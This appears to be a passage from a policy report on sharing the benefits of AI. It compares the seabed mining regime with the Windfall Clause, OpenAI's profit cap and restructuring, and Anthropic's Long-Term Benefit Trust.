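Members could avoid some of this argument by putting the money into a Common Heritage Fund for shared purposes. In July 2025 the Council asked the Authority's staff to develop the idea, but several countries wanted to keep every option open, according to *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing*. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet (2026), in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, criticised the Finance Committee's recent proposals. In the full version of their study, which Greenpeace (2026)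 published, they complain that equitable sharing has become "deferred redistribution". The complaint about delay is hard to dispute, although Greenpeace campaigns against seabed mining and would probably dislike any formula.

The missing formula may also be a legal obstacle to mining. Two researchers, Jaeckel and van Doorn, argue that the Authority has no mandate to approve mining until members agree on sharing, according to the mining.com article. But under the 1994 agreement, a state whose company plans to mine can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" any pending application. Nauru made such a request in 2021, and the deadline passed in 2023 with the rules unfinished.

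If Jaeckel and van Doorn are right, a country that opposes mining has a reason to leave the sharing rules unfinished, so a clause meant to spread the gains from mining could help block it. Forty-five countries have called for a moratorium or a precautionary pause, mostly out of concern for the marine environment.

### Exploration contracts and the American route

Exploration has gone ahead anyway, with 31 contracts in force at the end of January 2026, according to the International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026). Nineteen were for nodules, eight for sulphides and four for cobalt-rich crusts. The oldest date from 2001. China sponsors five, more than any other country. None of these contracts permits commercial mining, and the Council approved no mining at its March session, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026).

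Seven of the nodule contracts cover reserved areas, which the 1982 treaty set aside for the Enterprise and developing countries. Nauru and Tonga sponsor two of the seven, but both contractors are subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. Reserving sites did not give small countries the means to mine them, which is why the original treaty also required technology transfer. The Enterprise has never mined anything. Jaeckel (2016) considered its future uncertain and thought the whole system was not yet ready to share benefits effectively.

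In 2025 the Trump administration began encouraging companies to use the 1980 American law instead. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied to NOAA for permits covering many of the areas that its sister companies were exploring under contracts with the Authority. According to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026), the Authority then opened an inquiry into whether the company was still meeting its contractual obligations, and the Nauruan and Tongan subsidiaries took the Authority to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

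These were the first contentious cases before the tribunal's seabed chamber, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). In July 2026 the tribunal let the inquiry continue but told the Authority to respect the companies' right to due process. The same month, the Council extended the Nauruan subsidiary's contract by five years because the subsidiary had met the criteria for renewal. The Metals Company can therefore stay in the international system while it asks a government outside that system for permission to mine.

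NOAA has certified the company's exploration application, an early step towards a licence. Conservation groups sued over the certification in September, saying the agency had released none of the relevant documents for public review, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company said on November 9 that it expected a decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

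Other companies have followed. By October, the areas they had claimed under American law were comparable in size to those under the Authority's contracts, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. Whether the American permits would be lawful internationally is disputed. The Authority's Council, which has been working on a mining code since 2014, will resume negotiations in March 2027.

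### What early agreement achieved

States can agree on a principle of sharing while the gains are still hypothetical, and that principle can last. The 1994 agreement reaffirmed the common heritage and kept equitable sharing, although the industrial states were in a strong position to demand its removal. The paper on Mars notes that developed countries objected to the seabed terms and that spacefaring nations rejected similar language in the Moon Treaty, and it assumes that no successful model for sovereignty on Mars can require equitable sharing. That assumption goes too far, because Britain, Germany and Japan objected to the rest of the 1982 package but all belong to a treaty that requires equitable sharing.

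However, they had little to lose by accepting a share that nobody had defined. A company that promises "a fair portion" of its AI profits also risks little until it specifies a percentage, a date and a list of recipients.

The history of the holdouts is more discouraging. The countries best able to mine stayed out of the 1982 treaty, so the others improved the terms to attract them. The United States got much of what it had asked for and still did not ratify. It can now license mining without paying the Authority a royalty, while the members wait for a mining code. This may also tempt members to leave, since a country that follows the rules could lose the best sites to American companies.

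These countries were not impartial even in 1982, because it was already clear which countries had companies that might mine the seabed, though nobody knew when mining would become profitable. OpenAI's 2023 appeal to deliberate while the stakes are low has the same problem. A likely winner has little reason to promise the others a share if the only uncertainty is the size or timing of the gains.

One remedy is to delay a treaty until the important countries have joined. The 1994 agreement could take full effect only after 40 states had accepted it, including at least seven of the countries that had invested early in seabed mining, at least five of them developed countries. A rule like this prevents a treaty from taking effect when its only members are countries with nothing to share, but it also lets the leading countries collectively veto its terms.

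The 1994 changes were partly a surrender to that pressure, but there were also good reasons for them. The production limits were a guess because the industry had not produced anything yet, and the Enterprise might have spent a great deal of public money on mines that never made a profit. It was sensible to correct such mistakes before mining began, although the countries with the most leverage decided which terms counted as mistakes.

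### Where AI differs

States could declare the seabed common property without taking it from anyone, but the leading AI models already have owners, so a claim to share their benefits needs a basis other than territory. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did not directly help make it. One reason they give is that new inventions depend on a "global tree of knowledge" to which many people have contributed. They also mention that René Cassin, who helped write the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, saw science as part of the common heritage of mankind.

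The idea of common heritage can therefore apply to more than places, at least as a moral argument. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh separate the claim to a share of the benefits from any right to govern the technology, and leave the design of institutions to later work. Negotiators tried to settle both who benefits and who governs in the seabed treaty, which needed a court, a council and hundreds of pages of rules.

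The Authority can also grant mining companies the exclusive right they need to a site, which they would prefer other countries to recognise. This may be why The Metals Company has kept its international contracts. AI developers need no such right from an international body, but they do need chips, electricity and customers, so countries that supply these have more leverage than countries that can only appeal to a principle.

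Nodules will still be on the seabed after another decade of meetings, but if negotiations over AI take that long, the leading companies may have earned much of the money and gained much of the power before the talks end. An AI agreement without the United States would also leave out the country where most of the leading developers are based, whereas the Authority's members include serious contenders in seabed mining even without the United States.

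Some writers on AI propose offering reluctant countries benefits in exchange for cooperation. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing the resources needed to build AI, sharing access to finished systems and sharing the money those systems earn. They suggest that leading states could offer such benefits to countries that comply with safety rules. *Sharing the AI Windfall* makes a similar case to the United States, arguing that sharing could make possible international agreements that help all the states involved.

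This would give the strongest country a selfish reason to take part, which the 1982 treaty largely failed to do. It would also let that country decide how much to give and on what conditions. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to coerce weaker ones, and that sharing AI resources or access could spread dangerous capabilities. Royalty payments carry no comparable security risk, so money may be easier to share than the technology.

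## The Windfall Clause and the sharing of extreme profits

The seabed treaty promised every country an equitable share but did not specify a formula. The Windfall Clause is a proposal for AI companies to commit to a formula for sharing extreme profits while those profits are still hypothetical. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested it, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Windfall Clause*, and *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), developed at the University of Oxford, worked it out in detail. A company that signs the clause agrees to give away a rising share of its profits if they ever reach a noticeable fraction of the world's yearly output. Signing is voluntary, but the commitment is binding once made.

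### The formula

The clause works like income tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profits within its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues defined the brackets by a company's yearly profits, before income tax, as a share of everything the world produces that year. They offered the brackets as an illustration and expected others to improve on them.

The International Monetary Fund projects that world output will reach $123.6 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. A company with $2 trillion in profits that year would have earned the equivalent of about 1.6 percent of world output, and would owe the following.

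| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | The company's profits in this bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%–0.1% | 0% | $123.6 billion | $0 |
| 0.1%–1% | 1% | $1,112.4 billion | $11.1 billion |
| 1%–10% | 20% | $764.0 billion | $152.8 billion |
| 10%–100% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $2,000 billion | $163.9 billion |

The average rate is 8.2 percent, and the company keeps about $1.84 trillion before tax. The payment would come to about $20 per person if it were split equally among everyone alive, or about $164 per person if it went only to the poorest billion.

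O'Keefe's group call profits above 1 percent of world output a windfall, and they found no company in history that had earned one. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 percent of world output, so it would have owed nothing. Only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, reached the second bracket, where the rate is 1 percent, close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity. The bracket is there partly because a company that has made small payments for years will find it harder to argue in court that it never meant the promise to be binding.

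The formula is less generous than its top rates suggest. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had imagined sharing 5 percent of world output, but under these brackets a single company would have to earn about 16 percent of world output before it owed that much. The formula would also raise far less if several companies split the profits. If five companies each earned 0.9 percent of world output, they would together make $5.6 trillion and pay about $49 billion, while one company with the same total profits would pay about $876 billion. Several companies now compete at the frontier of AI, so a serious version of the clause would need lower thresholds or some way of counting the signatories' profits together.

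### The price of an early signature

A board might agree to this because the large payment is improbable and distant. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in a world economy of $268 trillion (in 2010 dollars). If that happened, it would owe about $488 billion a year indefinitely. They discounted future payments by 10 percent a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software companies, which gives the whole series a present value of about $65 billion. A 1 percent chance of owing that amount has an expected cost of $649 million.

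For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave away $414 million in the same dollars. Gilead gave that in a single year, whereas the $649 million covers the clause for all time, which makes the clause look even cheaper.

But the estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. If the same payments were ten years away and had a 20 percent chance of coming due, the expected cost would be about $340 billion, more than 500 times as much. Few boards would approve that much for goodwill. O'Keefe and his colleagues recognised that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall would be less likely to sign, and called the project time-sensitive.

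A company that signed could hope for loyal customers, easier recruitment and less risk that a government would seize its profits. These benefits would begin at once, decades before any large payment. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, set a precedent. It made so much from uranium for the atomic bomb that it feared nationalisation, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined because he didn't want people to notice how large the profits were.

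### A reason for the leader to sign

OpenAI's 2023 appeal relied on uncertainty about which company would win, because companies that might lose want insurance. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) found a reason to sign that can hold even when everyone knows which company is ahead.

In their model, which extends an earlier one by Armstrong and others, companies race to build transformative AI and each decides how much speed to give up for safety. If the winner has skimped on safety, a disaster may destroy the prize for everyone. The model uses the term "enmity" for how much a company minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a company considers a rival's victory as good as its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When the companies know each other's capabilities, the chance of avoiding disaster equals the leader's lead divided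 by the enmity, up to a maximum of 100 percent.

A pledge to give away part of the prize reduces the enmity between companies, because they have less to fight over and the losers value some of what the donations achieve. If *t* is the pledged share and *d* is how much worse a donation is than winning the prize, measured on the same scale as enmity, the pledge multiplies the enmity by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *td*).

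If the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.8, the chance of avoiding disaster without a pledge is 0.2/0.8, or 25 percent. If every company pledges half the prize to causes it values 80 percent as much as keeping the money (*t* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2), the enmity falls to about 0.44 and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 45 percent. The leader now values the prize at only 90 percent of what it was worth before, but is much more likely to avoid disaster and receive it. Its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41, so it gains from the pledge even though it already expects to win.

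This is probably the best argument for a front-runner to sign, but it works only if the pledge is large. At 8.2 percent, the average rate for the $2 trillion company, the chance of avoiding disaster rises only from 25 to 27 percent. Bova and colleagues also assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, that the winner keeps its word, and that a disaster would hurt all the companies equally. A leader that wrongly believed its system was safe would see no reason to pay for extra safety.

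### Contract law and directors' duties

American courts do not usually enforce a promise to make a gift if the giver gets nothing in return. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose that the company sign a contract with a distributor, which would receive the money and pass it on. In return, the distributor would provide something such as setting up programmes and publicising the company's gifts. Even a one-sided promise might be enforceable, because American courts have traditionally favoured promises to charities. Courts in California and New York also look for evidence that somebody acted on the promise, and creating the distributor should count as such evidence.

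Shareholders could still complain that the directors gave away the company's money. In Delaware, the legal home of many major American corporations, courts generally defer to directors' business judgment but expect gifts to be reasonable. They have used the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate donations, 10 percent of taxable income, as a guide. Payments under the clause could exceed that limit in a windfall year.

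Defenders of the clause reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the company signed it. For example, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million. By 2013 he had made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay for the head of a small company, but the options were a reasonable gamble when the board granted them.

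Timing also helps the distributor, because a shareholder would normally have about three years from the signing to sue, and later payments would not restart the clock. Delaware courts are also reluctant to cancel contractual rights that an innocent outsider has acquired. O'Keefe's group concede that a court might depart from precedent for such an unusual contract. Their argument also applies only to early signatories, since directors who signed just before a windfall would have to justify a very large expected cost.

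### Escaping the obligation

A company might try to avoid the clause by booking its profits in a subsidiary that had not signed it, so O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits. They also think the law would stop a company from paying everything out in dividends before meeting its obligation, because dividends must come from what remains after liabilities. If a company sold its AI to another company outside the clause, the sale price would count as profit, so selling at full value would not help its shareholders.

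Companies that never report large profits are harder to deal with. A company could stay below the threshold for years by spending its income on more data centres, or by charging low prices to gain customers and influence. Anthropic, for example, was valued at $2 trillion before any company had earned a windfall. The clause could use market value instead of profits, since shareholders would object if managers tried to push it down. But a company might then owe billions in a year when it made a loss.

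The alignment researcher Jan Leike doubted that any drafting could hold up against a signatory's lawyers. In a 2020 critique, which later appeared as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he argued that a signatory with profits of $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for that year alone. If the drafters had spent $10 million, the signatory could outspend them by a million to one. Leike found no precedent close to that ratio. He put the ratio below a thousand to one even in the "McLibel" case, in which McDonald's sued two British activists who spent about £30,000 over ten years.

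Leike admitted he had made up his numbers, and they are too high for the illustrative brackets. At 2026 output, a company with $11 trillion in profits would owe just under $2 trillion, so spending $10 trillion to avoid the bill would be foolish. The ratio would still be 200,000 to one. A commenter replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, and that past some point the result depends on the judge and the evidence. That is a fair answer to the arithmetic, but a company with $2 trillion at stake could spend some of it on changing the law.

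The clause has a more specific weakness under English law, according to *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a post by a law student. Suppose the company sells its technology cheaply before the windfall arrives, and the distributor sues for the payments it has lost. An English court estimates such a loss from the chance that the payments would have come, and ignores chances it considers "remote speculation". The company can then argue that it owes almost nothing because a windfall was improbable, which is also why it signed the clause.

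Even after the windfall, breaking the contract might be cheaper than keeping it. If the $2 trillion company thought it had a 60 percent chance of losing in court and expected legal fees of $5 billion, default would cost it about $103 billion on average instead of $164 billion. Every large debtor faces the same temptation, though, and a court can order a company to pay a debt once the sum is certain. The danger of a breach is greater before the windfall, when nobody can prove what the promise is worth.

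The student suggested having a panel of experts set the damages, but expected the company to insist on including AI sceptics. Both sides could declare in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, though a court might strike this out as a penalty. A promise of shares looked easier to enforce, because English courts treat some shares as unique and are more willing to order a company to hand them over. The companion post *England & Wales & Windfalls* also doubted whether English courts would enforce duties of good faith, which O'Keefe's group had counted on to deter evasion in the United States. The student shelved the project in 2023.

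All these remedies work only if the company still obeys courts. O'Keefe's group accept that a signatory with windfall profits would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts in several stable countries, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. The last suggestion is ingenious, but it too would require someone to make the company comply, in this case by handing over the AI.

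In *Predistribution over Redistribution*, an essay for the Collective Intelligence Project, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning instead expect that states would split, regulate or nationalise a company long before it earned 1 percent of world output in profit. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue of about 0.4 percent of world output at its peak in the 1970s, and the government broke it up. The clause is therefore useful only if a company becomes richer than any in history while governments tolerate it and courts can still enforce the clause. That could happen, since American antitrust law does not forbid a monopoly gained without anticompetitive conduct, but the range of cases is narrow.

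### Choosing the recipients

O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three kinds of distributor. The first was a fund run by experts in fields such as public health and economics, who would pay for whatever did the most good. The second was a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third would fund teams that used AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals, and its board would consist of governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives.

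These designs trade effectiveness against legitimacy. Some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, seem to do more good per dollar than cash payments, which is a reason to let experts allocate the money. But nobody elected the experts, and a person who gets nothing from them has little reason to accept their judgment. Equal payments are easier to defend politically, although $20 a year would hardly change anyone's life. The report proposed safeguards for the experts' fund, including barring managers from approving grants that mainly benefit their own country.

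A government could avoid the problem by taxing the windfall and letting elected representatives spend it. O'Keefe's group agree that taxes are often more legitimate and easier to enforce, and they would accept a well-designed global tax in place of the clause. They object that a national tax would mostly benefit the citizens of a country that is already rich. If the company's home country taxed the profits and left the clause in place, the company would pay twice.

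### Money without control

The clause leaves the company in charge of its technology. O'Keefe and colleagues write that they "largely avoid discussing who ought to control advanced AI". Even if the company paid in shares, they would want the shares to be non-voting.

A fund could buy ordinary shares in AI companies and give everyone in the world a vote, but this would be very expensive. Directors also commonly use defensive measures to stop an outsider from acquiring even 10 to 15 percent of a company. At Alphabet, Google's parent, the founders' special shares would make meaningful control impossible to buy.

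The clause might even make a company harder to control. It appeals to companies partly because people who expected payments would press their governments not to interfere. A dividend could give billions of people a financial interest in a company's growth, including growth they would otherwise have wanted to slow.

### Spreading ownership beforehand

Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, object that the clause takes effect only after wealth has become concentrated, when its owners may already be too powerful to tax. They prefer "predistribution", which means giving people skills, tools and income-earning assets in advance. Their examples include public investment in computing and electricity in poor regions, cheaper AI access there, and a national fund that owns shares in AI companies. Truck drivers, for instance, could receive shares in the autonomous trucking companies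 that replace them.

Their earlier essay understates what the clause would raise. It says that a company with profits of 10 percent of world output would give away about 1.81 percent of those profits. Under the clause's brackets, the company would give away 1.81 percent of world output, or about 18 percent of its profits. But it would still keep more than four-fifths, so their main criticism still applies.

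Some of Huang and Manning's remedies are better than others. They point to the GI Bill of 1944, which paid for American veterans' education and helped them buy homes and start businesses. It worked in an economy that needed educated workers. If AI eventually does most work better than people, training will lose much of its value, but a share in the company that owns the AI will not. Early ownership also solves much of the enforcement problem, since people who already own shares don't have to sue for them later. But it costs the company something today, and poor owners may sell their shares before they are worth much. Huang and Manning accept that some redistribution may be needed as well.

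### No known signatory

No AI company is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. Valenti, a self-described non-economist, wrote in the proposal *The Intelligence Dividend* that the idea "has mostly sat on the shelf". OpenAI helped to fund the 2020 report, and the report's lead author gave an OpenAI email address, so the company almost certainly knew about it.

Companies have preferred to design their own promises, such as Anthropic's pledge of 5 percent of its shares to a fund within the company. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had not settled who would choose the beneficiaries. Valenti would combine the Windfall Clause with a fee of a few dollars per megawatt-hour on the electricity that large AI data centres use. At $3, a one-gigawatt centre running all year would pay about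 $26 million. That is tiny compared with a windfall, but the centre would owe it even if no windfall occurred.

The most direct successor is the Windfall Trust, named after one of the distributors in the 2020 report. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, researched the legal structure, investments and payout rules for a trust that would provide a worldwide income floor. In late 2024 it was turning the work into a separate organisation. The Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* says that the trust's assets would belong to all of humanity and that payments would go to the poorest people first, gradually raising the floor. The 2020 sketch, by contrast, made everyone an equal beneficiary from the start.

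The Trust has since turned towards advising governments. Anna Yelizarova, one of its founding researchers, still argued for a global dividend in *The Missing Institution*. But CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* describes the Trust as a "policy accelerator". Its work now covers lost jobs, concentrated wealth and shrinking tax revenue, according to IACC's *Adrian Brown*. It has published a Policy Atlas, which IFOW's *Windfall Policy Atlas* describes as a collection of social policies including worker retraining and universal basic capital. The Trust said in *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* that it wanted to help individual countries prepare economic plans. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* announces projects including the Trust's national working groups.

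This change makes sense if companies will not sign, because the trust would then have no money to distribute. It gives up a major convenience of the clause, which needed no new law, but it lets a government collect from companies that never volunteered. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed doing this with a bill for a public stake in AI companies. *'Make AI work for ordinary people'* (Munis, 2026) reported that the bill would pay people $1,000 a year.

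## OpenAI's profit cap and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote a public purpose into their structures before they were worth much. OpenAI put a nonprofit in charge and limited how much its investors could earn. Anthropic didn't limit investors' earnings, but arranged for independent trustees to choose most of its directors. Both later needed enormous amounts of money, which gave investors a chance to ask for different terms.

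### The capped returns of 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing, more than donors were likely to give. They did not want an ordinary company that answered to shareholders, so they created a for-profit partnership, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could sell stakes to investors.

The partnership limited each investor's return to a multiple of their investment. The limit for the first round was 100 times, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors, who would be taking less risk. Any returns above the limits would go to the nonprofit.

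Suppose an early investor paid $10 million for the right to 1 percent of all the partnership's payouts over its life. The cap would limit this investor's total return to $1 billion. If the partnership paid out $50 billion, the investor's 1 percent would be $500 million and the cap would make no difference. If it paid out $500 billion, 1 percent would be $5 billion, so the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. Like the Windfall Clause, the cap affected only extraordinary profits.

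The nonprofit was best placed to enforce the cap, since it would receive any returns above it and its board ran the partnership. Only a minority of the board could hold financial stakes, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. State attorneys general, who supervise charities, could step in if the board neglected its duties, but members of the public could not, although OpenAI's stated purpose was to benefit all of humanity.

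But the board that enforced the cap could also agree to loosen it. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed the terms so that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, the cap would double about every four years. A limit of 100 times the original investment would rise to more than 600 times within a decade, so a patient investor might never have reached it.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

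The nonprofit's control over the company faced its hardest test on November 17, 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him then left.

The board could dismiss the chief executive, and no investor had the legal power to overrule it, but it could not make employees stay and work for a successor. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. They had money at stake as well as loyalty, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

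People still disagree about why the board acted. Gioino writes that safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason. The law firm WilmerHale, which conducted an independent review, concluded that the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of worries about product safety or the company's finances.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and his co-author Idan Reiter think the episode reveals a flaw in the whole design. In a paper that Gioino describes, they find only three companies that gave "mission guardians" the power to override investors: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli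 licensee. Seven American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in Unilever. Unilever then overrode the directors and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors thought Altman could not be trusted to run the company safely and dismissed him, but he got his job back and they lost their seats. Leading safety researchers later left too.

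This is a fair warning against using a drastic power without the support to carry it through, but it is weaker evidence that guardians make companies less safe. Three companies are a very small sample. Nobody knows whether the researchers would have stayed if the board had never acted, and not acting would also have left Altman in charge.

### The recapitalisation of October 2025

Investors soon asked for formal changes. Those who put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company did not convert to a more conventional structure within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese group that led a $40 billion funding round in 2025, could reduce its contribution if OpenAI did not finish the conversion by the end of that year.

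OpenAI's first plan, which it published in December 2024, would have left the nonprofit with a large shareholding but no control. Former employees and outside academics asked the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, to block the plan. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025, and removed the profit cap. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 percent of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors received the rest.

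The foundation therefore exchanged a claim on everything above the cap for a fixed share of the whole company. Whether this was a good exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps for all investors and employees totaled $1 trillion.

| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's claim under the caps | Foundation's 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
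| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

If the caps add up to *C*, the two claims are worth the same when the company is worth *C*/0.74, or about 1.35 times *C*. The foundation is better off with shares below that value, but gives up more and more above it, in the outcomes OpenAI had designed the cap for. The deal partly compensates for this with a warrant, which entitles the foundation to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The old claim was also less valuable than it appears in the table if the caps were growing by 20 percent a year.

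OpenAI argues in its defence that a foundation with shares can help people now, without waiting for profits that may never come. The foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. In March 2026 it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). That $1 billion is less than 1 percent of what the foundation's shares were worth at the time of the deal.

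### The attorneys general's conditions

The two attorneys general let the deal go ahead on conditions, most of which concern control. The foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from releasing a model, even one that otherwise meets the rules for release.

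The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but may only observe meetings of the company's board. Within a year, at least one other foundation director also had to have no seat on the company's board. OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance. It also promised California that it would stay in the state.

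These terms let two state attorneys general enforce OpenAI's mission, and neither depends on the company for a job or a return on investment. Both are elected, so this is the closest OpenAI's structure comes to democratic control. But one answers to the voters of Delaware, a state of about a million people, and neither answers to anyone outside the United States. They can object to a change in the company's structure, but they have no general right to decide which systems it builds.

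Fried doubts that the conditions will hold. Gioino reports that almost every foundation director is also a director of the company, so directors will often supervise their own decisions. Fried says Altman selected the current board, and Fried does not expect it to do "anything crazy" soon. He worries more about later boards, which would be no more constrained than the 2023 board. If OpenAI's structure hurt the price of a public share offering, he would also not be surprised to see the company go back to the attorneys general for easier terms.

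OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. This alarmed some critics, but Fried thinks it matters little while the attorneys general still require the foundation to focus on safety. He is probably right, because a committee with a veto is much harder to ignore than a word in a mission statement.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave the nonprofit tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024 to enforce its original purpose. He claimed that Altman and others had turned the charity into a source of private wealth. On May 18, 2026, a federal jury ruled against him, as Gioino reports, although former directors testified that Altman had misled them.

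Musk was an awkward champion for the public because he owned a rival AI company that would have gained if OpenAI had lost. But few other people could have brought such a case, because the people a charity is supposed to benefit normally have no right to sue, while a donor has at least some connection to its promises. If a donor with Musk's money could not undo the restructuring, the attorneys general are the only outsiders with much hope of enforcing its terms.

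### How Anthropic's trust elects directors

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Fried points out that OpenAI had to adapt an existing nonprofit each time it needed funds, while Anthropic's founders could have chosen any structure they liked.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors must balance that purpose against the financial interests of stockholders and the interests of anyone the company's conduct materially affects. Delaware law lets only stockholders sue over this balance, so someone who loses a job to Claude and owns no shares cannot bring such a suit. In a listed company, the stockholders who sue must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million worth is about 24,100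 shares.

Anthropic thought this legal form was not enough by itself. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that AI might bring unprecedented harms and benefits to outsiders, and that laws and social norms have not caught up. It also says that public benefit and commercial success rarely conflict in everyday decisions, so the trust is mainly for the unusual cases in which they do.

Anthropic's trust holds Class T shares, which let it elect directors but give it no share of the profits. The trust was originally meant to elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust's appointees became a majority of the board on April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined, according to Kingston,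 a business ethics professor.

The trust soon lost its majority on the board. loops (2026) explains in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four directors resigned in May and that the trust had not replaced him by October 7. This left three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders. For several months, then, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break most ties on the board that supervises him. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

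The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and receive pay only for their time, the company said when Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined them in June. They choose new trustees in consultation with the company. By late October, the other trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty.

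*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and choose directors who share their concerns. The company must also warn them before certain major steps, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives them time to act through those directors.

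Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support this, since none of them built a career in technical research on AI risk. Their backgrounds matter less if they choose expert directors, but those directors will have to judge whether a model is safe enough to release while relying on the company's staff for much of their information.

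### Who can change the trust

Critics of the trust have worried for years that it might lose its power as soon as it tried to use it. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the website AI Lab Watch complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. With OpenAI in mind, AI Lab Watch also warned that the real distribution of power in an AI company may differ from the one on paper.

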